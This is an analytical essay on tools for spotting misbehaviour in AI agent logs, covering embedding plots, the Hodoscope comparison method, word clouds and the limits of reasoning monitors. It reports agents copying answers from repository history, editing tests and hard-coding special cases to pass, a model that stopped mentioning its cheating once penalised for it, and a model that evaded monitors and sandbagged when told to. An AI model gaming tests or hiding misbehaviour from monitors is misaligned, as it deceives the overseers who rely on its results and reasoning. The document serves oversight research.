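With $k = 10$, a score of 0.4 means that on average four of a text's ten nearest neighbours in the original space are still among its ten nearest dots in the plot. A random layout would score about $k/(n-1)$. The scores of single points are often more useful than the average, because colouring the dots by score shows which regions to distrust. *t-viSNE* (2020) describes interactive views for judging a t-SNE plot, but leaves the problem of clusters in random data to future work. A high score is not evidence that the plot's gaps and areas are accurate, since t-SNE preserves neighbours better than either.

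The most informative check uses the original embeddings. A user who suspects a cluster around "set project" can compare the cosine similarities within the selected group with those between the group and the rest, or compute the group's silhouette score from the original distances. The user can also run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings and colour the dots by cluster. If a separate group of dots on the plot contains several thoroughly mixed colours, the grouping may be a product of the projection.

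A group that the user picked because it looked tight will tend to score above zero even in noise, so the fair comparison is with a group picked in the same way from scrambled embeddings. A low score doesn't disprove a cluster. Bergam and colleagues sampled from two real clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, noise made all the distances nearly equal, but t-SNE still showed both clusters. t-SNE's insensitivity to an added constant, which exaggerates weak clusters, can also filter out this kind of noise.

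### Plotting reasoning by its distance from the answers

Text embeddings have no built-in connection with success. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, plotted the reasoning of language models on multiple-choice questions using numbers that do have one. Their unit is a reasoning state $s_i$, which consists of the question and the first $i$ thoughts. For each possible answer $c_j$, they ask the same model how probable that answer would be if it came next, and convert this into a distance:

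$$d(s_i, c_j) = p(c_j \mid s_i)^{-1/|c_j|}$$

where $|c_j|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. (This quantity is also called perplexity, but has nothing to do with the setting in t-SNE.) A state in a question with five options thus becomes five numbers, which they scale to add up to 1. They put the correct answer first for every question, so that different questions can share a plot, and add a landmark for each answer. t-SNE then projects everything to two dimensions. Separate panels show the first fifth of the states, the second fifth and so on, with darker shading where there are more states, in blue for runs that ended correctly and red for the others.

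Zhou and colleagues used 50 questions from each of four datasets: AQuA (mathematics), MMLU (exam questions), CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. On AQuA they compared Llama models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and accuracy rose from 15.8% for the smallest to 84.4% for the largest. By the last fifth of the reasoning, the larger models' states were clustered more densely around the correct answer. They also report that incorrect runs converge on their answers earlier than correct ones, and that the intermediate states of correct runs more often match the final answer.

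They argue that their claims rest on the original distances and not on the plot. This is true of some claims, but not of the claim that a run's "speed" correlates very strongly with its accuracy. Speed is the straight-line distance from the run's first state to its last, divided by the length of its path. They compute it from positions on the t-SNE plot, where long distances are unreliable. Recomputing it from the original numbers would be easy and more convincing.

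The finding about incorrect runs uses the original numbers. It is based on each state's distance to the final state of its run, and on a fitted rate at which this distance shrinks per step. The distance shrinks faster in incorrect runs (p = 0.008). This rate measures how steeply a run approaches its answer, which is not quite the same as how early it settles. A run that reached its answer at the first thought and never moved would count as slow, because its distance would hardly shrink. This difference may also explain how incorrect runs can converge faster even though their intermediate states match their final answer less often.

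The plots can also show structure that isn't in the data. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so each state has two numbers that add up to 1, and one determines the other. A t-SNE plot spreads this one number over two dimensions, so any shape beyond a line comes from the projection. A histogram of the number for each fifth of the run would show the same information without this distortion.

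Zhou and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict whether a run would succeed, using the answer distances and whether each state already favoured the final answer. When a model answers a question several times, the predictor's output weights each run's vote. With ten runs per question, this improved accuracy for most combinations of model and method, though often only a little. On StrategyQA, with up to 50 runs, the weighted vote exceeded 65%, while an ordinary majority vote levelled off at around 30%. That gap is hard to interpret because guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%. A baseline so far below chance suggests a systematic fault, which the predictor may have partly corrected. A predictor trained on AQuA raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 4.5 points, but some other transfers brought no benefit. The random forest uses the answer distances rather than the plot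 coordinates, so its success is stronger evidence for the usefulness of the distances than for that of the plot.

The method needs a fixed list of answers and a model whose probabilities are available, so it can't be used with many commercial models or for most agent tasks. For code, Zhou and colleagues propose sampling many programs, grouping them by how many tests they pass, clustering each group and using the cluster centres in place of the answers. One could then measure how far a coding agent's state is from typical working solutions and from typical failures, provided the sampled programs cover the ways the task can go wrong.

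## Comparing groups of runs on one embedding plot

Most of a coding agent's actions are routine, and an embedding plot of them gives little hint of which clusters deserve attention. Hodoscope narrows the search by comparing groups of runs. Zhong and colleagues reason that misbehaviour is rarely equally common across groups. For example, one model may cheat where others don't, or one benchmark may have a loophole that others lack. Hodoscope plots all the groups together and colours the places where one group's actions are more concentrated than the others'. Unlike Docent and Inspect Scout, which search transcripts for a stated behaviour, it doesn't require users to describe the misbehaviour in advance.

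Users can group runs by any field in a log's metadata. They can compare models on one benchmark, one model on two sets of tasks, or successful runs with failed ones.

### From groups to a density difference

Hodoscope embeds the two-line summary of each tool call and projects all the groups together with t-SNE. Before projecting, it copies actions from the smaller groups, adding a little random noise, until every group has as many points as the largest. Without this step, the largest group would supply most of the neighbours and largely determine the layout.

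If the groups differ greatly in size, the copying could make them look more different than they are. When one group is 30 times as large as another, each action in the small group gets about 29 near-copies of itself. These copies could form a tight cluster away from similar actions in the large group, as repeated phrases can on a plot with one dot per occurrence. The group sizes in Zhong and colleagues' tests were probably too similar for this to matter much.

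The tool then discards the copies and estimates how densely each group covers each part of the plot. It places a small, smooth hill on every dot and averages the hills, a technique called kernel density estimation. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ actions at positions $y_i$, the density at a point $p$ is

$$\hat f_g(p) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \frac{1}{2\pi h^2}\, e^{-\|p - y_i\|^2 / 2h^2}$$

where $h$ is the width of the hills. Dividing by $n_g$ puts large and small groups on the same scale. The density difference is the group's own density minus the mean density of the others:

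$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $K$ is the number of groups. The user picks a group, and the plot turns red where $\Delta_g$ is positive and blue where it is negative.

The width of the hills follows a standard rule, $h = 1.06 \cdot \min(\sigma_x, \sigma_y) \cdot n^{-1/5}$, where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the dots along each axis and $n$ is the number of actions. The width is about 0.27 times the smaller standard deviation for 940 actions and about 0.14 times for 26,375. If the tool applies the rule to each group separately, as the paper suggests, two groups of different sizes that behaved identically would not quite cancel out. The larger group would look slightly red at the centres of clusters and slightly blue around their edges. Zhong and colleagues say the prominent clusters looked stable across reasonable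 widths, and they present the colours as a visual guide, not a statistical test.

### Why the brightest patch may not be the biggest difference

Here is an invented example with 4,000 actions in group A and 8,000 in group B:

| Region | Group A | Group B | Difference in shares | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's history | 80 (2.0%) | 16 (0.2%) | 1.8 points | 10 to 1 |
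| Running tests | 1,200 (30%) | 2,000 (25%) | 5 points | 1.2 to 1 |

Someone looking for misbehaviour would probably care more about the history region, because the actions there are ten times as common in group A. But the colour shows a difference in density, which is the difference in shares divided by the region's area. If the two regions cover equal areas, the test region is almost three times as bright as the history region. If t-SNE instead places the history actions in a tenth of that area, the history region is 3.6 times as bright as the test region, even though the agents' behaviour is the same.

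t-SNE's habit of evening out densities may actually help here. Suppose it gave every dot the same amount of room. After balancing, the history region would have 176 dots (160 from group A and 16 from group B) and the test region 4,400, so the test region would cover 25 times the area. The history region would then glow nine times as brightly. With perfectly even dots, the colour would depend on the ratio of the shares and not on their difference, which suits a search for rare behaviour.

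Real plots even out densities only partly, and the smoothing works in the opposite direction for very small clusters. When a cluster is narrower than the hills, the estimate spreads its few dots over the full width of a hill, so the cluster shows up only faintly even if every dot belongs to one group. Counting the actions in a region, as in the table, is a safer way to measure how much two groups differ there.

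### Choosing which actions to read

For users who prefer a list to a picture, Hodoscope can also put a group's actions in order for review. The first is the action with the highest density difference. After that, the tool repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(i) = w(\Delta_g(y_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \|y_i - y_j\|$$

where $S$ is the set of actions already picked. The weight $w$ is 1 at the group's largest positive density difference, 0.1 where the difference is zero and 0 at the most negative value. The second factor is the distance to the nearest action already on the list.

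Suppose the first pick comes from a bright red cluster. Another action in that cluster, with a weight of 0.95 but a distance of only 0.1 from the first pick, scores 0.095. An action in a fainter red patch, with a weight of 0.4 and a distance of 2, scores 0.8, so it comes next. The list therefore includes actions from several red areas, which helps the reader find different kinds of behaviour but gives few examples of each.

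### The flaw in Commit0

*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python libraries from a specification, a set of tests and source files with the function bodies removed. The benchmark blocked access to the original repositories on the web so that agents couldn't copy the code. OpenHands, the organisation behind the harness of the same name, later used Commit0 in a public leaderboard, but gave agents each repository with its full history, where they could read the answer.

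Zhong and colleagues compared the leaderboard's runs from 15 models. When they selected MiniMax-M2.5, a cluster of actions that read the repository's history turned red on the plot. The raw calls showed that the agent was finding the original code and copying it, which nobody seems to have noticed before. A simple rule later matched 163 of the model's 940 actions, or 17.3%.

OpenHands then removed the history and ran the models again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, published the results for five of them:

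| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, and the smaller version of Commit0 has 16 libraries. So MiniMax-M2.5 probably went from eight completed libraries to three, and the other models probably lost two each. The case against MiniMax-M2.5's original score is strong, because the score fell by more than half, the runs took almost four times as long, and the logs show the copying.

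The evidence on the other four models is weaker. Neubig infers from their drops that they also used the history to some degree, which is plausible. However, agents often vary between repeated runs, and a change of two libraries could be chance for any one model. DeepSeek's runs also became faster after the repair, which is odd if it had lost a shortcut. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* mentions Claude Opus among the models that copied from the history, but Neubig's table has no new score for it.

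The inflated scores had already affected published advice. OpenHands (2026) announced the leaderboard three weeks before the correction and singled out GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 for their strength at building software from scratch, which Commit0 measures. GPT-5.2-Codex still completed half the libraries after the repair, but DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by 40%, to match MiniMax-M2.5's. Neubig blames the benchmark's setup, not the models.

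### Two known problems found again

Zhong and colleagues also tested the tool on two known problems. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any pass is a sign of cheating. The researchers compared 26,375 actions by GPT-5 on these tasks with 6,966 on the original, solvable versions. Several clusters turned red, including edits to the tests, special cases inserted into the code, and hidden variables that made a function behave differently when the tests called it. The reviewers identified these types of cheating by reading 12 actions.

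The other problem concerned iQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose first evaluation on SWE-bench used outdated software images. As with Commit0, the repository's history contained the answers. Zhong and colleagues compared the model's 4,006 actions with 7,853 actions by four other models. A red cluster appeared around 79 of the model's actions, 2.0% of its total.

These rediscoveries are less convincing than the Commit0 finding. Two of Hodoscope's three authors also wrote ImpossibleBench, so they knew what kinds of cheating to expect, and they had adjusted the summary prompt using harmless actions from that benchmark. They describe the SWE-bench test as blind, but the exploit was already public when they published, and they were the only reviewers in all three cases. Each review took them less than ten minutes. Someone unfamiliar with reward hacking could take longer or see nothing wrong with the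 same cluster. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the cheating when given one of the calls.

### How soon the list reaches a confirmed case

To measure the benefit without relying on a reviewer's judgement, Zhong and colleagues used fixed rules to mark confirmed cases. On ImpossibleBench a case is an edit to a test file, and on the other two benchmarks it is an action that reads the repository's history. They then recorded the position of the first confirmed case in the list for the group known to contain it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten repeats, each with a random half of the actions and a new projection:

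| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| With older, cheaper models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| Clustering baseline (HDBSCAN) | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

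The results for random order depend almost entirely on how common the misbehaviour is. If $M$ of $N$ actions are confirmed cases, the first one appears on average at position

$$\frac{N+1}{M+1}$$

in a random order. With 163 cases among 940 actions on Commit0, this is 5.7. On ImpossibleBench, where the rule matched 297 of 26,375 actions, it is 88.5, and on SWE-bench, with 132 of 4,006, it is 30.1. (The SWE-bench rule covers more ways of reading the history than the 79 actions above.) Hodoscope therefore helps most with rare behaviour. It reaches the first case about 23 times sooner than random order on ImpossibleBench, 10 times sooner on SWE-bench and 6 times sooner on Commit0.

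The saving in reading is more modest. With Hodoscope, a reader reached the first case after reading the equivalent of 2% to 5% of an average transcript. Zhong and colleagues' figures imply that someone reading actions in random order would need to read about 9% of a transcript on Commit0, 36% on SWE-bench and two and a half transcripts on ImpossibleBench. So on Commit0 and SWE-bench, a reader sampling single actions at random would probably find a case within one transcript's worth of text.

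Comparing groups is Hodoscope's central idea, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. Without the comparison, the list starts with the densest parts of the target group, and the average ranks are 1 on Commit0, 62 on ImpossibleBench and 4 on SWE-bench. On Commit0, one in six of MiniMax-M2.5's actions read the history, so these actions formed a dense cluster that would have stood out on a plot of that model alone. On SWE-bench, the rank with the comparison was 3, and the difference is well within the spread. On ImpossibleBench, only 1.1% of actions were test edits, and ordinary work filled the densest areas. The average rank of 62 has a standard deviation of 72, so finding a case there without the comparison was mostly luck.

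Without any density weighting, the method only tries to spread its picks across the plot, and it did worse than random order on all three. This is probably because spreading out the picks leads to isolated dots at the edges, while the misbehaviour was in compact clusters.

Removing the summaries hurt results most on SWE-bench, where the resulting rank of 31 is no better than random order. GPT-4o-mini and an older OpenAI embedding model did about as well as the default models, and better on ImpossibleBench. Both date from 2024, before the agents being tested, so the method doesn't seem to need a summariser as capable as the agents.

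The clustering baseline uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and treats isolated points as noise. Zhong and colleagues ran it on the other groups' dots and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. They gave the baseline an unfair advantage by using the confirmed cases to choose its main setting separately for each benchmark, but it still did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks, and much worse than random order on SWE-bench. The baseline ranks actions by how unusual they are for the other groups, without checking whether the target group repeats them, so an odd command that an agent issued once can rank above a frequent exploit.

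All the methods except random order use the positions on the plot. The comparison lacks a method that uses the original embeddings, such as one that checks which groups each action's nearest neighbours come from. Including one would show whether drawing the actions in two dimensions improves or worsens the ranking.

### What the ranks leave out

The ranks apply only if the reviewer has already picked the right group. Commit0 had 15 models, so a reviewer who read the top action from each could need up to 15 actions to reach the first case. The experiment also had no group without misbehaviour, so it does not measure how long someone would read through harmless red patches before concluding that a model has not misbehaved.

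Reaching a case only helps if the reviewer recognises it, and they may not see another one soon. The first 20 actions on Hodoscope's list contained an average of 5.6 confirmed cases on Commit0 (3.3 in random order), but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench (0.2 in random order) and 1.3 on SWE-bench (0.7 in random order).

Zhong and colleagues say the true ranks could be even better than the reported ones, because strict rules miss some forms of cheating. But the rules can also count legitimate behaviour as cheating. The SWE-bench rule counts every look at the repository's history, and programmers often look at it for ordinary reasons.

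The experiment measures the list, but in the tool's documentation Zhong and colleagues recommend the interactive plot, which they find more intuitive and effective for human exploration. They may be right, since the plot lets a person see a whole cluster at once and search for similar commands. However, the only evidence for the plot is the three reviews by its developers.

### Misbehaviour that the comparison misses

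A density difference disappears when every group does the same thing. If $m$ of $K$ groups share a behaviour to the same degree, and the rest never do it, the formula leaves a fraction

$$\frac{K-m}{K-1}$$

of each guilty group's density. With five guilty models out of 15, 71% remains, and the cluster is still easy to see. With all 15, nothing remains. If all five models in the SWE-bench comparison had run with the same outdated images and read the history equally often, the plot would have shown no difference between them.

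It may then help to compare one model's runs across several benchmarks, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, because an exploit that works on only one of them would still stand out. Grouping runs by score might also help, since successful cheating moves a run into the passing group. But passing runs tend to come from easier tasks, so many of the differences on that plot would be unrelated to cheating.

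The method can also miss very rare behaviour. If an agent deletes an important file once, that action is one dot among thousands. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. This is a serious gap for severe misbehaviour, because even one instance can matter.

The opposite error is also possible, because Hodoscope counts actions rather than runs. A single run stuck in a loop might repeat the same failed command 80 times and produce a red patch that looks like a habit of the model. Counting the distinct runs and tasks in a patch would reveal this.

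Even a real difference between groups may not be a fault. One model may tend to write a small script to reproduce a bug, while another reads more of the code first. Differences in tasks or harnesses can also create red patches, so the cleanest comparison gives every group the same tasks and tools. By design, the reviewer decides whether a difference found with Hodoscope is a problem. This is reasonable for a tool meant to find unfamiliar problems, but it means a red patch alone is not evidence of misbehaviour.

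### Giving the examples to a language model judge

Once a reviewer has found a new kind of cheating, a language model judge could check the remaining runs for it. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench. They picked six actions from the red clusters and added them to the judge's prompt, with short comments on why each was cheating. The original prompt already included instructions to look for cheating and never to accept changes to tests.

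The AUC in the table is the probability that a judge gives a random cheating run a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns show how many cheating runs the judge catches when it wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

| Judge | AUC, original prompt | AUC, with examples | Caught, original prompt | Caught, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
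| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges, though GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at that false-alarm rate. They made GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest judge, considerably worse. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples made it focus on particular patterns instead of using its own broader reasoning. They tried only one set of six examples, so a different set might do less harm.

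The examples also came from the benchmark used to test the judges, which should have made them more useful than examples from elsewhere. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini with the original prompt caught about twice as many cheating runs as GPT-4.1 with the examples. Anyone who can afford the stronger judge would gain more by switching to it than by adding examples to a weaker judge's prompt.

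## Word clouds of reasoning

An embedding plot with one dot per phrase shows which phrases are alike, but not how often agents wrote them. A word cloud shows frequency by printing more common phrases in larger type. It needs no embedding model or projection, so it has none of t-SNE's distortions. Its errors come mostly from how the tool counts phrases.

### From reasoning texts to a cloud

AgentDiagnose can build a word cloud from the verbs, nouns or verb-noun pairs that its parser extracts from the reasoning texts. It can also use n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. For example, "I should check that nothing broke" contains four 3-grams: "I should check", "should check that", "check that nothing" and "that nothing broke". N-grams require no parser and keep the agent's wording, but many are fragments with little meaning.

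The tool counts each phrase across all the runs and shows more frequent phrases in larger type. In Ou and colleagues' example, "create project" is one of the frequent verb-noun pairs. A user can click on one or more phrases to list the runs that contain them.

The list of runs a phrase came from is more informative than the phrase's size. A large "create project" could mean that many agents created projects, many tasks asked for one, or a single agent got stuck. Ou and colleagues don't report how many runs the phrase came from.

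### One loop against nine runs

Suppose ten agents work on GitLab. One gets stuck in a loop and writes "create project" 40 times, while the other nine each write "fork project" three times:

| Phrase | Occurrences | Runs | Occurrences per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "create project" | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| "fork project" | 27 | 9 | 3 |

Word clouds typically make text height proportional to the count. "Create project" is then about 1.5 times as tall as "fork project" and, because it is also two letters longer, covers about 2.6 times the area. A reader would think creating projects was the most common activity, although nine of the ten agents never mentioned it.

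Counting each phrase once per run reverses the ranking, giving "fork project" a count of 9 and "create project" a count of 1. Clicking on "create project" in the original cloud would also reveal the error, because only one run would appear, but a user with no reason to doubt the cloud may not click.

Run counts hide the loop, which a developer may well want to find. The last column of the table helps reveal it, since many occurrences of a phrase per run are a good sign of repetition. Run counts also favour phrases from long runs, which contain more text. If all nine "fork project" runs attempted the same task, they would be weak evidence of a general habit, so it helps to count tasks as well.

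### Negation, synonyms, echoes, order and outcome

Some errors remain whichever way the tool counts. If an agent reminds itself at every step "I must not edit the tests", "edit test" will appear large in a cloud of verb-noun pairs. Someone looking for reward hacking could then wrongly conclude that the agent cheated. A cloud of 3-grams would at least include "must not edit".

Word clouds count synonyms separately, which can make a common action look rare. If agents write "create project" 12 times, "make project" 10 times and "start repository" 9 times, each phrase looks less important than "open page" with 15, although together they appear 31 times. Merging phrases with similar embeddings before counting could help, but it might also merge opposites such as "create project" and "delete project", which appear in mostly the same contexts.

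Agents also repeat what they have read. An agent that restates its task at every step fills the cloud with the task's vocabulary, and many prompts prescribe fixed wording. In Ou and colleagues' example of an agent shopping for a bike seat, the reasoning text opens with "Let's think step-by-step" and closes with "In summary, the next action I will perform is". The prompt probably required both. The closing phrase alone contains seven 3-grams, which would dominate the cloud if every step ended this way, without revealing anything about the agent. Removing phrases that appear in the prompt or task description before counting keeps most of this repetition out of the cloud.

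A cloud also discards order, so an agent that edits the code and then tests it gets the same cloud as one that tests before editing. It leaves out outcomes too, so "create project" is the same size whether GitLab created the project or rejected the request.

### Inverse document frequency

A common way to suppress uninformative phrases is to multiply each count by the inverse document frequency, which is low for phrases that occur in many documents. With runs as the documents, the weight of a phrase $w$ is

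$$y_w \ln \frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $y_w$ is the number of occurrences, $N$ the number of runs and $N_w$ the number of runs that contain the phrase. If the prompt makes every agent use a phrase, then $N_w = N$, the logarithm is zero and the phrase disappears.

But this makes the error with the loop much worse. "Create project" gets a weight of $40 \ln 10 \approx 92$ and "fork project" gets $27 \ln(10/9) \approx 2.8$, so "create project" goes from 1.5 times the size of "fork project" to 32 times. Counting runs instead of occurrences would still give "create project" the larger weight, at 2.3 against 0.9.

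*Fightin’ Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) explains that the method is designed to favour words that appear many times in one document and in few others, which helps a search engine identify what that document is about. It is therefore good for finding unusual runs but bad for summarising what most runs did. Like a density difference, it also hides any fault that all the agents share.

Monroe and colleagues also criticise stop lists, which delete common words such as "the" and "to" before counting. They study political speech, and point out that a stop list would delete "her" from a debate about abortion. In agent transcripts, a stop list could delete "not" and "again", and "again" is a useful sign of a loop.

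### Contrasting successful and failed runs

Two clouds side by side, one for successful runs and one for failed runs, are hard to compare because the same routine phrases are large in both. Monroe and colleagues developed a better method for finding the words that distinguish two groups of speakers. Applied to agents, it starts with the log-odds ratio, which compares how strongly the two groups favour a phrase:

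$$\hat\delta_w = \ln \frac{y_w^{s} + \alpha_w}{n^{s} + \alpha_0 - y_w^{s} - \alpha_w} - \ln \frac{y_w^{f} + \alpha_w}{n^{f} + \alpha_0 - y_w^{f} - \alpha_w}$$

Here $y_w^s$ and $y_w^f$ are the counts of the phrase in successful and failed runs, and $n^s$ and $n^f$ are the total counts of all phrases. The prior $\alpha_w$ acts as a small number of imaginary extra occurrences, which keeps the ratio finite when one group never uses the phrase, and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the $\alpha_w$. Dividing by the estimated standard error then gives a z-score:

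$$z_w = \frac{\hat\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^{s} + \alpha_w} + \dfrac{1}{y_w^{f} + \alpha_w}}}$$

The next table is an invented example with 20,000 phrases in each group and $\alpha_w = 0.5$:

| Phrase | Successful runs | Failed runs | Difference | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open page" | 2,100 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| "verify result" | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1.08 | 4.2 |
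| "parse calendar" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| "create project" | 10 | 40 | −30 | −1.35 | −3.9 |

Ranking by the difference puts "open page" at the top only because it is common, while ranking by the log-odds ratio puts "parse calendar" at the top because it is rare. Ranking by the z-score puts "verify result" at the top, whose difference is both large and well supported.

Monroe and colleagues found the same pattern in speeches about abortion in the US Senate. The most Democratic word by difference in proportions was "to", and the most Republican was "the". Ranking by log-odds ratio filled the lists with odd words such as "bankruptcy". The z-score brought out words about women and their rights for the Democrats and about babies for the Republicans. A few function words still ranked too high, so they recommend a stronger prior, with each $\alpha_w$ proportional to the word's frequency in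 a larger collection. For agents, that collection could be the reasoning from other tasks.

However, the formula treats every occurrence as independent, so loops can distort it as much as they distort the cloud. Suppose all 40 occurrences of "create project" in failed runs come from one looping run, while the 10 in successful runs come from ten different runs. If each group has 100 runs and the formula counts runs instead of occurrences, the phrase appears in 10 successful runs and 1 failed run. The z-score changes from −3.9 to 2.3, so the phrase now appears to be a sign of success rather than failure.

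A z-score beyond 1.96 usually counts as significant, but about 100 of 2,000 phrases would pass that threshold by chance. Successful runs also tend to come from easier tasks, so comparing successful and failed runs of the same task is safer.

### How well people read word clouds

Word counts need to be readable as well as correct. *Taking Word Clouds Apart* (Felix, Franconeri and Bertini, 2017) tested how well people read them in four online experiments. The experiments varied how each word's value was shown (font size, colour intensity, a bar or a circle) and how the words were arranged (in rows, in columns or scattered as in a typical cloud).

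| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how much two marked words differ in value | 60 | Bars and circles gave smaller errors than font size and colour, and scattered words gave the largest |
| Find a given word among 50 | 60 | Font size and colour were about 1.2 seconds faster, with little difference for words of low value |
| Choose which of four medical specialties 24 words describe, in 10 seconds | 150 | No clear difference between the ways of showing value |
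| Study 24 words from complaints about a hospital for 30 seconds, then describe the problems | 150 | Little clear difference, and words with no values shown did at least as well |

So a word cloud is poor for comparing frequencies, which its type sizes are meant to show, but people get the general idea from it about as well as from other designs. Larger words also draw attention. In the last experiment, participants more often noticed problems whose words were large, though Felix and colleagues had not planned this analysis. This helps the reader if the sizes are right, but in the example with the loop, it would draw attention to the one unrepresentative run.

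The arrangement of the words matters more when a cloud mixes several topics. In *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs*, Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues showed people 25 words, with five clues to each of five hidden categories. For example, the clues for "restaurant" were "menu", "waiter", "dishes", "tablecloth" and "bill". Participants had 15 seconds to name as many categories as they could.

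In the first experiment, with 57 people, scattered clouds scored 1.37 categories lower than columns that each held one category. Eye tracking of ten other people suggested why. Their gaze moved within a category about twice as often as between categories when the words were in columns, but moved between categories about four times as often as within one when the words were scattered.

Colouring the words by category recovered much of the loss. In a second experiment, with 53 people, an ordinary black cloud scored 1.54 out of 5, the same cloud with one colour per category scored 2.83, and coloured columns scored 3.42. In a third, a cloud with words both coloured and grouped by category scored 3.32, nearly as high as the 3.45 for columns. Most participants preferred columns for the task.

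These results probably overstate the benefit for reasoning texts, because Hearst and colleagues chose clear categories and grouped the words by hand. Phrases from agents overlap more, and a clustering algorithm would have to group them. Font sizes in the experiments were also random, so the results don't show whether people can read frequencies from them. Hearst and colleagues cite a survey of 4,306 users of Wordle, a word cloud program, in which about half didn't understand what the font size meant.

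For analysis, a sorted list of phrases, with one bar for the number of runs and another for the number of occurrences, would be better than a cloud. The list could still link each phrase to its runs, which is the most useful feature of AgentDiagnose's clouds.

### Whether the reasoning explains the action

Even a perfect list would only count what agents wrote. It would explain their behaviour only if the reasoning texts were faithful, meaning that they reported what determined the actions.

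One way to test this is to give a model a hint and see whether it mentions the hint in its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These models are old, and using a hint takes little reasoning, so the rates may not apply to long agent tasks. But if an agent mentioned a leaked answer in a quarter of the runs that used it, a phrase count would understate the number of such runs by a factor of four.

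Training can widen this gap. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model as it worked on coding tasks. The stronger model often wrote openly about its plans to cheat, and GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking by reading the reasoning than by reading the actions alone. The researchers then penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed such plans. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped writing about it. On a word cloud, the phrases about cheating would shrink, which would look like an improvement.

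OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model's monitorability (how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misbehaviour) is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Gizmodo reports that the model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that monitorability was lower at most output lengths.

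The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model had instructions to hide. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages in the reasoning, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags came from monitors that read the reasoning, as OpenAI's internal monitors do, some of the drop could be due to what Astra leaves out of its reasoning. A comparison of word clouds from the two models would have the same problem.

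Reasoning texts could become even less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, an architecture that can do more of its computation without producing text. They mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning.

An agent's reasoning is still worth reading. An agent that writes about a plan to cheat gives the reader a strong reason to open the log, even if many others cheat without writing about it. Most failures also involve no concealment, and an agent that misreads a web page or forgets part of its task will often reveal the mistake in its reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI still monitors its models' reasoning and has credited this with helping to reduce misbehaviour. OpenAI also says that the results for Astra make other kinds of auditing more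 important.

The presence of a phrase in a word cloud is therefore better evidence than its absence, but either way the actions need checking. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a tool that automates part of this check by asking a language model whether each action matches the one implied by the previous step. The tool can catch an agent whose actions differ from its stated plan, but not one that follows the plan for a reason it didn't state.

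## Timelines of states

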